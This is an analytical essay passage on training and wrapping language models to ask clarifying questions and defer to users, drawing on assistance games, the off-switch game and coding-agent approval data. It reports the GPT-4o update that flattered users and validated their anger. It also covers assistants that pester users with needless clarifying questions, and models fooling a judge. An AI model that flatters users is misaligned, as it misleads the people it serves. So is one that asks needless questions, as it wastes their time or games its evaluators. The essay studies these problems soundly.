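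The finding is evidence against the simplest version of the view that deference needs no special design, in which a capable model only has to think more to see when it should ask. But fewer questions can also be a good sign, because a model that knows more has less to ask about and can sometimes cover several meanings in one answer. When asked about Santa, Gemini listed the actors from several versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every interactive method, including REVOIR, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering several meanings doesn't work when an assistant has to choose a single action, such as booking one flight.

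Models set to high reasoning effort also asked few questions in a test of web search. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) tested eleven models on searches with one to three deliberate ambiguities each, with reasoning effort set to the maximum wherever a model allowed it. Without a hint that a search might be ambiguous, no model averaged more than 0.84 questions per task. Prompting the models to watch for ambiguity raised their average F1 score for detecting it, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, from 45% to 65%. Correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%.

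*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave better probability estimates, but reasoning effort had no consistent effect. Larger models might therefore give a wrapper like REVOIR better estimates, even if they don't ask better questions on their own.

Despite their scale, frontier models in late 2026 were still poor at judging which questions were worth asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. In one task, a vehicle had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best route, while a similar-sounding deadline for a second vehicle made no difference. The test was strict, since the operator answered only questions about specific objects and gave no information in response to "any other constraints?" The models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that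 mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98% of tasks, compared with 5 to 28% when they had all the facts from the start, so planning ability was not the main obstacle.

### Other run-time methods

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, without allowing corrections. A correct guess was worth 1 point in an animal game and 10 in medical diagnosis. Suppose asking a question deducts 0.05 points and would raise the chance of a correct guess from 90% to 93%. The expected gain is 0.03 points in the animal game, so the agent should guess, and 0.3 points in the diagnosis, so it should ask. A fixed confidence threshold would treat both cases the same, because the agent is 90% confident in each.

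The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, never asking earned 0 and the rule earned −0.96. If its beliefs are accurate, an agent that asks only when it expects a net gain shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks. The most likely explanation is that the language model overestimated how much it would learn from asking.

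*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of GOOD, stayed closer to Bayes' rule. Its system had a language model role-play a person with each candidate goal, and used the probability the model gave to the user's actual words. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more likely to come from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The list also included a person with no specified goal. If this person fitted the user's words best, the system treated the true goal as missing and proposed new ones. This partly remedies a prior that leaves out what the user wants, but it works only if the user's words are unlikely under every goal on the list.

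The later version of GOOD acts on a set of goals when the set's estimated strength is at least 0.85 and the variance is low enough. Ma and colleagues note that users could adjust these limits to their tolerance for risk, but the agent doesn't assess the stakes itself.

### Costs and limits

A wrapper could be very competitive on date because it needs no training, so a developer could put it around a new model within days of release. However, it uses more tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens, depending on the budget, while ReAct used 2,600. At the low end, REVOIR's answers were about as good as ReAct's, and it asked the user about two fewer questions while using roughly 8,000 more tokens. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard token costs as marginal next to the user's time, which is reasonable for a small model but less obvious for an expensive one. They give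 no figures for delay. With five questions and five intents, REVOIR generates 25 imagined replies per turn. These can be generated in parallel, but the stages before and after them have to run in order.

REVOIR also plans only one step ahead, evaluating each question as if it will act as soon as it has the answer. Suppose an assistant has to arrange a meeting in person if two people are in the same city, and by video otherwise. Each person is equally likely to be in London or Paris, and the assistant can ask about only one at a time. Learning where one of them is leaves the chance that they are in the same city at 50%, so neither question seems worth asking, although the two answers together would determine which kind of meeting to arrange.

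None of the five models in the REVOIR experiments was among the strongest available, and the advantage might shrink or grow with better ones. All the users were simulated, but nine people checked samples of the question-answering results. They agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic scoring in 41 of the 57 comparisons where they had a preference. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user gave unhelpful replies, such as "I don't remember exactly," to a fifth of the requests for clarification.

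Real people may be less helpful than that when something goes wrong. In an experiment with 19 participants, Tang and colleagues found that 43% of people's replies after a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. An assistant that acts first and relies on the user for a useful correction would often not get one. A bare "no" is enough in the film example because only one other film remains, but with five possible intents it leaves four.

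### What remains of the guarantee?

In the off-switch game, deferring to a perfectly rational human never lowers the expected payoff. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a similar result for REVOIR. Before subtracting any penalty for asking, the expected value of a question is never negative, provided the agent picks the best action from a fixed set. The proof assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and assigns each reply the probability its current belief implies. Its current belief then equals the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by the probability of each reply. In the film example, the user says "1947" with probability 0.7, which raises the agent's belief in the 1947 film to 1, and "1994" with probability 0.3, which lowers it to 0, so the average is still 0.7.

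Language models don't reliably satisfy this condition. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures violations by how well a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next revision, which a Bayesian's belief should not predict. For example, a model might grow surer of whatever it already favours, raising its probability for the 1947 film from 0.7 to 0.85 after any reply. A useless question would then appear to be worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, more than the 0.7 from answering, so the assistant would ask it. If instead the model starts at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7, the assistant answers at once and is wrong 30% of the time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates become less Bayesian as an interaction gets longer. It also reports that in the early rounds models' stated beliefs follow Bayes' rule less closely than their internal ones, which could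 affect REVOIR because it relies on stated ratings.

The wrapper does keep the comparison that the off-switch result depends on and, unlike a network trained end to end, leaves a record of it that people can inspect. If an assistant sent the salary file to the wrong team without asking, engineers could check whether it had failed to list the right team, given that team too little weight or underestimated the harm.

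But the numbers in the comparison come from a learned model, which weakens any guarantee based on them. One model supplies nearly all of these numbers, so an interpretation it never generates will be missing from the intents, the imagined replies and the ratings. In the kitchen experiment, the same Llama model also stood in for the real user. A misunderstanding shared by the assistant and the simulated user would therefore have been hard to detect, although the benchmark's own program scored the finished breakfast.

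The wrapper also controls less than the off switch does. It decides whether to ask before acting, and leaves the action to the language model. In the kitchen, REVOIR asked all its questions first and then carried out the whole plan without asking any more, even if something unexpected came up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed it this way because their method can't yet estimate the value of a question in the middle of a plan. An agent that works for hours would need to make that estimate repeatedly, and people would still need a separate way to stop it.

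## Can language models be trained to act under uncertainty about the user?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' wrapper calculates the value of each question during the conversation, without changing the language model. Developers could instead train the model to ask good questions by itself. This is the most direct form of retrofitting, since it keeps the network and changes what the last stage of training rewards.

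### Scoring the whole conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with an outline of how this could work. It turns a chat into an assistance game:

- The hidden preference is a written description of a task, taken from a large collection of things people might want done.
- A language model plays the user. It knows the task, and developers could train it further on real chats to make it more lifelike.
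- The simulated user and the assistant exchange messages until the user ends the conversation.
- Another language model, which has also read the task description, judges whether the assistant completed the task.

For a coding assistant, the hidden preference could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, this method rewards a question for the better answer it makes possible later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks how the user wants the text split. A helpfulness judge preferred the code, and a correctness test gave both replies zero because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. But when Wu and colleagues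 simulated the next two or three turns and scored the outcome, the question scored much higher.

An assistant also has less to gain by misleading people, since fooling the simulated user earns no reward if the judge can tell that the task isn't done. If the user can't see all the tests, the assistant is even rewarded for fixing bugs that the user would never have noticed. But this protection depends on how accurate the judge is. If an assistant learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly counts as successes, RLHF's problem of fooled raters would return, with a machine as the rater.

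### Rewarding recovered details

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tried a very similar arrangement on requests for images. They started with long descriptions of photographs and had a language model split each one into separate details, such as the colour of a car. Every detail came with a yes-or-no check. They hid between 1 and 15 details per description, favouring the important ones, and rewrote the rest as a short, natural request. The assistant then questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what it was asked. At the end the assistant wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was

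u = hidden details present in the final description / details hidden.

An assistant that recovered 8 of 10 details therefore earned 0.8.

This reward is closely related to the value of information. Suppose the request alone would earn 0.15, the first answer raises that to 0.25 and the next raises it to 0.40. The two gains total 0.25, the final score minus the starting score. The assistant's questions can't change the starting score, so training for a high final score also trains for questions with a high total value, provided the assistant makes good use of the answers. Training used 32 conversations per request and compared each score with the group's average, to remove the effect of lucky requests. If a request mentions a beach, nearly every conversation will recover the sand, so guessing it earns almost no credit.

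The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With a simulated user who answered one question per hidden detail, it recovered the following shares of the hidden details:

| Assistant | Without asking | After asking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training did not make the model better at guessing, so the improvement came from the conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could stop answering at any point, expecting it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. Even with impatient users, it did slightly worse than the other version, recovering 65.9% compared with 69.1%.

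The trained assistants were less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they usually asked too few, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. They had little reason to learn when to stop, because training fixed the number of questions in advance and did not penalize asking them.

For the study with people, the team published its plan in advance and analysed 456 sessions by 76 participants. It relaxed one rule, a cut-off on session time, by five minutes, which affected three people. In each session, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone did three sessions with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. The team measured similarity by turning texts and images into vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them,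 which is 1 for a perfect match. The gains below are measured from the participant's first prompt to the result after the conversation.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
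| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant's advantage, adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions, was 0.034 for the description (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for the image (0.005 to 0.024). It had no significant advantage when people answered only one question or none, which again suggests that the advantage came from the questions.

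People gained about twice as much from the conversation in roughly 18% less time, though they read and wrote more. The improvement in the pictures is harder to judge, because a gain of 0.014 in cosine similarity has no obvious meaning for a customer. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, so they always knew exactly what they wanted, and both assistants kept asking questions until the participant stopped them. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn which questions to ask, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model can learn when asking is worthwhile.

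### Putting a price on questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained for that decision directly. Their assistant can guess what an ambiguous question means, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. Its reward is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant receives α and β along with the user's request. If asking would raise its expected accuracy by 10 points, it should ask when α is 2 and guess when α is 20. Covering another interpretation in eight extra words subtracts 5.6 points when β is 0.7 but 40 when β is 5, so long answers make sense only when words are cheap.

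In training, a language model plays the user and the assistant tries many conversations at each pair of prices. A guess can be right by luck, so the method looks for the course of action with the best average over all interpretations of the question, and trains only on conversations that followed it. The trained assistant, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, responded to the prices as intended. Two stronger Gemini models that only received instructions did less well, as the share of conversations with a question shows:

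| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more clarifying questions as the penalty for asking rose. Its successor asked fewer, without this training, so part of the problem may disappear as models improve. On ambiguous questions, both Gemini models answered more accurately than the trained Gemma but earned much lower rewards (−15.4 and −19.9, against 6.6) because they used clarifying questions and long answers poorly.

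The averages overstate how discerning the trained model is. Berant and colleagues also looked at individual requests where raising α from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the assistant asked. The assistant made the right change in 45% of these cases on a general-knowledge test and 62% on a test about financial documents. An agent that really compared the expected value of asking and answering would do much better, provided its estimates were accurate.

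Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for the content of a question and for the decision to ask it. They judge the content by how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, about 1.1. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" produces little gain because the reply tends to restate the request. "Which period are you asking about?" produces more when the user has left out the year. The copy that scores the questions has to stay fixed. When the model in training scored its own questions, its F1 score on the financial test, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

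The model's decision to ask depends on a bonus for asking about requests that the dataset labels ambiguous and a penalty for asking about clear ones. With the bonus, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, compared with 17% and 4% without it. Most of its asking therefore comes from labels that people attached to the data. Like the email assistant that asks only before deletions, such a model may have learned to react to a cue, here ambiguous wording, without weighing the consequences of a mistake.

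*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the assistance game. It rewards a model for using the right format and for asking questions that another language model rates highly, but never for finishing the task. Even so, success on simulated travel and restaurant bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 44.1%. But the training and test conversations came from the same collection. A simpler method, which trained the model to prefer conversations with clarification over failed ones without it, reached 45.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training examples. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that their reward does not penalize needless questions and could produce an assistant that asks long or repetitive ones.

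CollabLLM does account for the user's time. Its reward combines task success with a judge's rating of the interaction, and subtracts a penalty for the text the user has to read and write. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Prompting the untrained model to ask questions worked less well. People needed more time with it, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

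### The simulated user again

All these methods need a user model, and most get one by telling a language model to act like a person. *AssistanceZero* did best with a user model built partly from recordings of real players, and data from real people seems to help in conversation too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on what people had typed in real chatbot conversations.

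Next, 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human data won 58.1% (confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). In automated tests, a larger simulator trained on human data gave a significant improvement, but a larger model as the role-player did not, apparently because being more capable didn't make it more human.

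*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) suggests why. Developers train chat models to be perfect assistants, so when the models play users, they are cooperative and well organised, whereas real people are inconsistent and reveal what they want piece by piece. An assistant that practises with these simulated users has a misspecified user model and may never learn to handle incomplete answers.

This is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, whose simulated user was also a role-player but whose assistant pleased real people. The studies used different models, rewards and measures of success, any of which could explain the difference. The images study may have avoided the problem because its simulated user only had to answer questions about a fixed description, which left less room to behave unlike a person, and because its reward counted details instead of relying on a judge's impression. *UserRL* (2025),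 which trains assistants on eight kinds of interactive task, also reports some transfer to real users, but its test with real users had only five participants, as Pranav M R and colleagues point out.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made the simulated user less helpful by randomly replacing sentences in its replies with the word "inaudible". On a customer-service test, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded on 53.9% of tasks when it received full replies and on 41.2% when it lost about 40% of the sentences. Standard training with incomplete replies did not reliably help, whether the gaps were constant, mixed or gradually increased. On a booking test, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate changed by less than two percentage points.

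The agent struggled to tell what information it lacked. It listed as missing about half of the details it had already received, and telling it which ones really were missing did not make it act on them. Bao and colleagues got better results by having the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to get it. Rewarding the accuracy of these notes had lowered performance in earlier trials, so they instead used the notes to find points in different conversations where the agent was in the same situation. Training could then compare what the agent did next. On the booking test with incomplete replies, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 76.8% of tasks, against 72.0% with the standard method. The notes give a learned system a small, explicit record of what it doesn't know, although they contain no probabilities.

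### Uncertainty in the reward model

Developers can also build the uncertainty into the reward model that RLHF uses. In distributional preference learning, this model predicts a range of scores for each answer. An ensemble uses the disagreement among several reward models as a measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters, which also gives a range of scores for each answer.

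Suppose half the people asking a programming question are experts and half are beginners. Experts rate a terse answer 10 and beginners rate it 2, while everyone rates a longer answer 5. A single-score model gives the terse answer the average, 6, so the assistant learns to give that answer. With the full range of scores, a developer can use a more cautious rule, such as the average minus one standard deviation. The terse answer then gets 6 − 4 = 2 and the longer one still gets 5, so the assistant learns to give the longer one.

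Neither rule leads the assistant to ask whether the user has programmed before. Asking would let it give experts the terse answer and beginners the longer one, for an average of 7.5 before any deduction for the trouble of asking. For the assistant to learn this, training has to score what happens after the question, as the conversation-based methods do. An uncertain reward model makes an assistant cautious, which is different from making it defer.

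More ratings will reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, but not uncertainty that comes from real differences between experts and beginners. Ensembles and Bayesian models mainly help with the first kind, because they can flag an answer unlike anything the raters saw and so stop the assistant from exploiting a mistaken high score. They can still fail if all the models learned the same mistake from the same ratings. Developers also don't normally run the reward model alongside the finished assistant, so the assistant can't use the reward model's uncertainty about a particular user when responding to them.

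### Does the training reduce ordinary ability?

Customers would notice if an assistant that had learned to ask clarifying questions became worse at other tasks. The table gives results on clear questions and general tests. In the results from Berant and colleagues, "before" refers to the same model trained to answer directly. This is a fairer comparison than the original model because the directly trained model has already learned the expected answer format.

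| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trivia, F1 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Search-engine questions, F1 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Berant and colleagues | Clear general-knowledge questions, F1 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| Berant and colleagues | Clear financial questions, F1 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| Suh and colleagues | Requirements met in difficult real-world chats | 51.1% | 61.5% |
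| Wu and colleagues | Clear questions answered directly | 90.4% | 72.3% |

Models keep their knowledge after the training, and some scores improve. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found a similar improvement on the same collection of real-world chats with an even smaller model. The gains are mostly in how the assistant deals with people. Suh and colleagues found no significant change in numerical accuracy or in the correctness of code, so this training probably won't help an assistant catch up with a rival better at mathematics or programming.

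The last row shows the clearest loss. CollabLLM's training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but the model also began to question many clear requests. If 100 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous, these rates imply about 300 clarifying questions, up from about 100. Both before and after training, more than 80% of those questions would go to people whose requests were already clear. CollabLLM had not been trained on this kind of task. Li and colleagues' model asked for clarification less often on unfamiliar material, doing so for only about 6% of the trivia questions and 9% of the search-engine questions.

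The training takes little computing power by the industry's standards. Li and colleagues needed about 22 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips for a model with 7 billion parameters. The methods are variants of the reinforcement learning that developers already use, so a company could add them to its post-training without delaying a release by much. Large developers also know about them, since Microsoft researchers worked on CollabLLM, Amazon researchers on SpeakRL and Google researchers on the assistant with adjustable prices. But these papers don't establish that the companies use the methods in their products, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous questions in CollabLLM's test.

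The main gap in the evidence is that the trained assistants in the table are small, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues say nobody has tested whether their method carries over to much larger models. Asking the user good questions also can't make up for a lack of knowledge. On clear general-knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.9 without any of this training, while the trained Gemma scored 41.3. To produce a competitive assistant, the training would have to be applied to the strongest models, and only the companies that control those models' weights can do that.

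## Do customers want an AI that asks and defers?

The companies that control the strongest models could fairly cheaply train them to ask better questions. They are more likely to do so if customers will pay for this, and Russell has argued since before *Human Compatible* that customers will.

### Russell's market argument

The book argues that systems built to the standard model are poor at learning people's preferences, and that there is huge economic pressure to make products that learn them well. Shah, who disagreed with other parts of the book, said he would pay a lot for an assistant that learned when he likes to have meetings and then scheduled them entirely by itself.

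In conference slides, Russell (2017) wrote that even "subintelligent systems" need value alignment if they work around people, and that there are "strong economic incentives" to provide it. He asked whether all mistakes in labelling photographs are equally serious. A system trained only to make few mistakes treats labelling a person as an animal, which is insulting, the same as confusing two breeds of dog, which is harmless. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports his example of a domestic robot that is looking after hungry children, finds the fridge empty and might cook the family cat. Russell later argued that failures damage whole industries as well as the company responsible and its victim, which gives companies a reason to support strict standards early.

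Hadfield-Menell made a related case on AXRP. He said companies optimise for what they can measure, so a designer at Facebook has to work with users' behaviour on the site even if the company has a richer idea of what it wants to recommend. He thought assistance games could make those richer goals easier to pursue. He expected uncertainty about objectives to improve near-term products, but doubted that building it into then-existing systems would do much to reduce the largest risks.

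All of this supports learning preferences, but a preference-uncertain agent also asks questions when it is unsure and lets people interrupt it. Customers may value these features very differently. Shah's scheduling assistant is attractive because he would no longer have to answer questions about meetings, but the same customer might want a stop button that always works. A rival could learn preferences from an old calendar and put the stop button in ordinary software, so strong demand for learned preferences or a stop button needn't become demand for Russell's design.

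In the McKinsey interview *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Russell compares the ideal machine to a "perfect butler" who knows when to ask, rather than one who asks all the time. His example is a machine sent to fetch coffee in an expensive Paris hotel, where a cup turns out to cost €13. The machine should check whether the person still wants it or would rather wait ten minutes for something cheaper.

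### What a question has to be worth

The off-switch game can put numbers on the butler's judgement. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Acting at once yields 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. If the agent waits for a human who makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the delay costs c, the expected value is

0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.05 × e × (−20) − c = 9.5 − 10.5e − c.

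Waiting is worthwhile only if 10.5e + c is below 1, where e is the human's error rate and c is the number of points lost to the delay. If the human never errs, the delay must lose less than 1 point, which is a tenth of what the action is worth when it goes well. If the human errs 5% of the time, that limit falls to 0.475 points. At 10%, the agent shouldn't ask even if the delay loses nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not include c in the original game.

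Asking a human who always answers correctly gains at most the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss, here 0.05 × 20 = 1. The maximum gain falls to 0.2 when the agent is 99% reliable and to 0.02 at 99.9%, where it is barely worth the time it takes to read the question. An agent that rarely makes mistakes should therefore rarely ask, provided it estimates its own reliability accurately. An agent that is right 95% of the time but assumes 99.9% will skip questions worth fifty times what it calculates.

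Irreversible harm changes the result because it makes the loss much larger. The table gives the highest c at which it is still worth asking a perfect human.

| Probability the action is good | Loss of 20 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1 |

With a possible loss of 1,000 points, an agent that is 95% or 99% reliable would do better to do nothing than to act without asking, so it can gain from the action only by asking first. For an agent that is 99.9% reliable, asking is worth 1 point, the same as for the 95% reliable agent with a loss of 20, because mistakes are fifty times rarer but fifty times worse. If the user can undo a mistake in a moment, the loss might be only 1 point, and a 95% reliable agent should ask only if the delay loses less than 0.05 points. Usually it should go ahead and let the user correct it.

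The calculation treats each decision separately, so it undervalues questions whose answers apply to later decisions. If the machine can also use the answer about the €13 coffee for ten later purchases of the same kind, the question is worth roughly ten times as much. Asking a customer once about their budget can therefore make sense even when asking before every purchase doesn't.

Customers will also tend to count only the losses they bear themselves. Suppose the agent is 99% reliable and a mistake costs 1,000, of which 20 falls on the user and the rest on other people. The user will put up with a question that costs 0.2, though one that cost 9.9 would be worthwhile for everyone as a whole. In the same 2022 essay where he describes the incentive to set standards, Russell says the market is unlikely to sort good systems from bad, partly because of such effects on third parties.

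### How often coding agents stop

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, provide some of the best evidence of what people do when an AI asks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

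Claude Code most often stopped by itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Experience changes how people supervise the agent. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to prefer watching the agent and interrupting it over approving each action beforehand. This makes sense if most mistakes are easy to undo, as they often are in programming. Across the wider range of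 uses that Anthropic sampled, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic's staff intervened in their AI agent's work 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is what we would expect if human input is less useful when the agent is better, although the staff were also getting used to the tool.

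These figures show how people behaved with the products they had, and people may tolerate questions without liking them. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and some of the stops may have been unnecessary. People who have completed 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. Experiments with clarifying questions give a rough idea of how patient people are with them. In the image-description study by Pranav M R and colleagues, people stopped, on average, well before answering all 15 questions available to them, though some will have stopped because they were satisfied.

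The interruption data are good evidence that people want to be able to stop an agent. But a coding tool can provide this by halting the program, regardless of what its model has learned about human preferences. Customers would have a reason to pay for the kind of agent described in the off-switch theorem only if other agents started preventing users from stopping them.

### Approval without reading

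By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure had reached 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

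So people do engage with some kinds of question. If the agent can't predict which requests the user will refuse, a yes or no to a plan carries about 0.96 bits of information, compared with about 0.19 for a permission prompt (the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit). A reply about a plan can therefore give the agent up to five times as much information about what the user wants, and one plan may cover dozens of commands.

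Many users avoided the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips approvals, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Clicking "don't ask again" crudely applies one answer to many later decisions, so a user who approves a harmless command this way may also be approving a destructive one next week.

Anthropic then tested whether the prompts protected anyone. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a separate model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but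 none of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than people are at work.

The 86.4% of testers who approved the dangerous command can't simply replace e in the calculation above, because e also covers refusals of good actions. Let m be the chance that the human approves a bad action and r the chance that they refuse a good one. In the example with losses of 20, waiting is now worth 9.5(1 − r) − m − c, so it beats acting at once only if

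9.5r + m + c < 1.

When m is 0.864, the maximum value of a question falls from 1 point to 0.136. If the human also refuses more than about 1.4% of good actions, asking does more harm than good even if it takes no time. After 50 prompts, a question is worth at most 0.05 points. Each prompt leaves less attention for later ones, so an agent that asks too often makes its own questions less valuable. Treating e as a constant leaves out this effect.

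On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It reports that business customers who use this mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

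Its competitors have made similar changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with an AI reviewer. It also reports that users had been so frustrated by approval prompts that they removed the agent's limits altogether. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that at Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, about 7% of chats now include an interruption, and an AI reviewer is the default for new users.

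The market seems to have rejected frequent permission prompts fairly decisively. All three companies still have actions checked, but by another model. This is better for users whenever the classifier catches more of the dangerous actions and takes none of their time. But the agent can't learn anything from the classifier about the user's preferences that the user hasn't already revealed. The classifier can block the deletion of a database, but finding out whether the user would have preferred a different design for it still requires asking them. OpenAI says low-risk everyday actions in Codex should be frictionless and higher-risk ones should stop for review. This rule is close to the one the calculation supports, but it is stated in terms of risk and doesn't explicitly account for how unsure the agent is about what the user wants.

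### When users reward the wrong behaviour

RLHF is the best precedent for Russell's argument. It is meant to train a model towards goals that people can recognise but can't write down, which is much of the alignment problem. Companies adopted it because it made language models far easier to use, and customers could see the improvement in the first reply. Deference mostly prevents accidents, so its benefit is harder to see.

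The same method can also make a product worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

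Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But most of the formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Customers' immediate reactions favoured the worse version, which counts against the idea that a company can get a well-aligned product just by following its customers. The quick withdrawal is some evidence for Russell's view that bad behaviour is commercially costly. However, the fault was blatant, and OpenAI said it based the decision to withdraw on internal signals as well as user feedback. A model that flattered users more mildly might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

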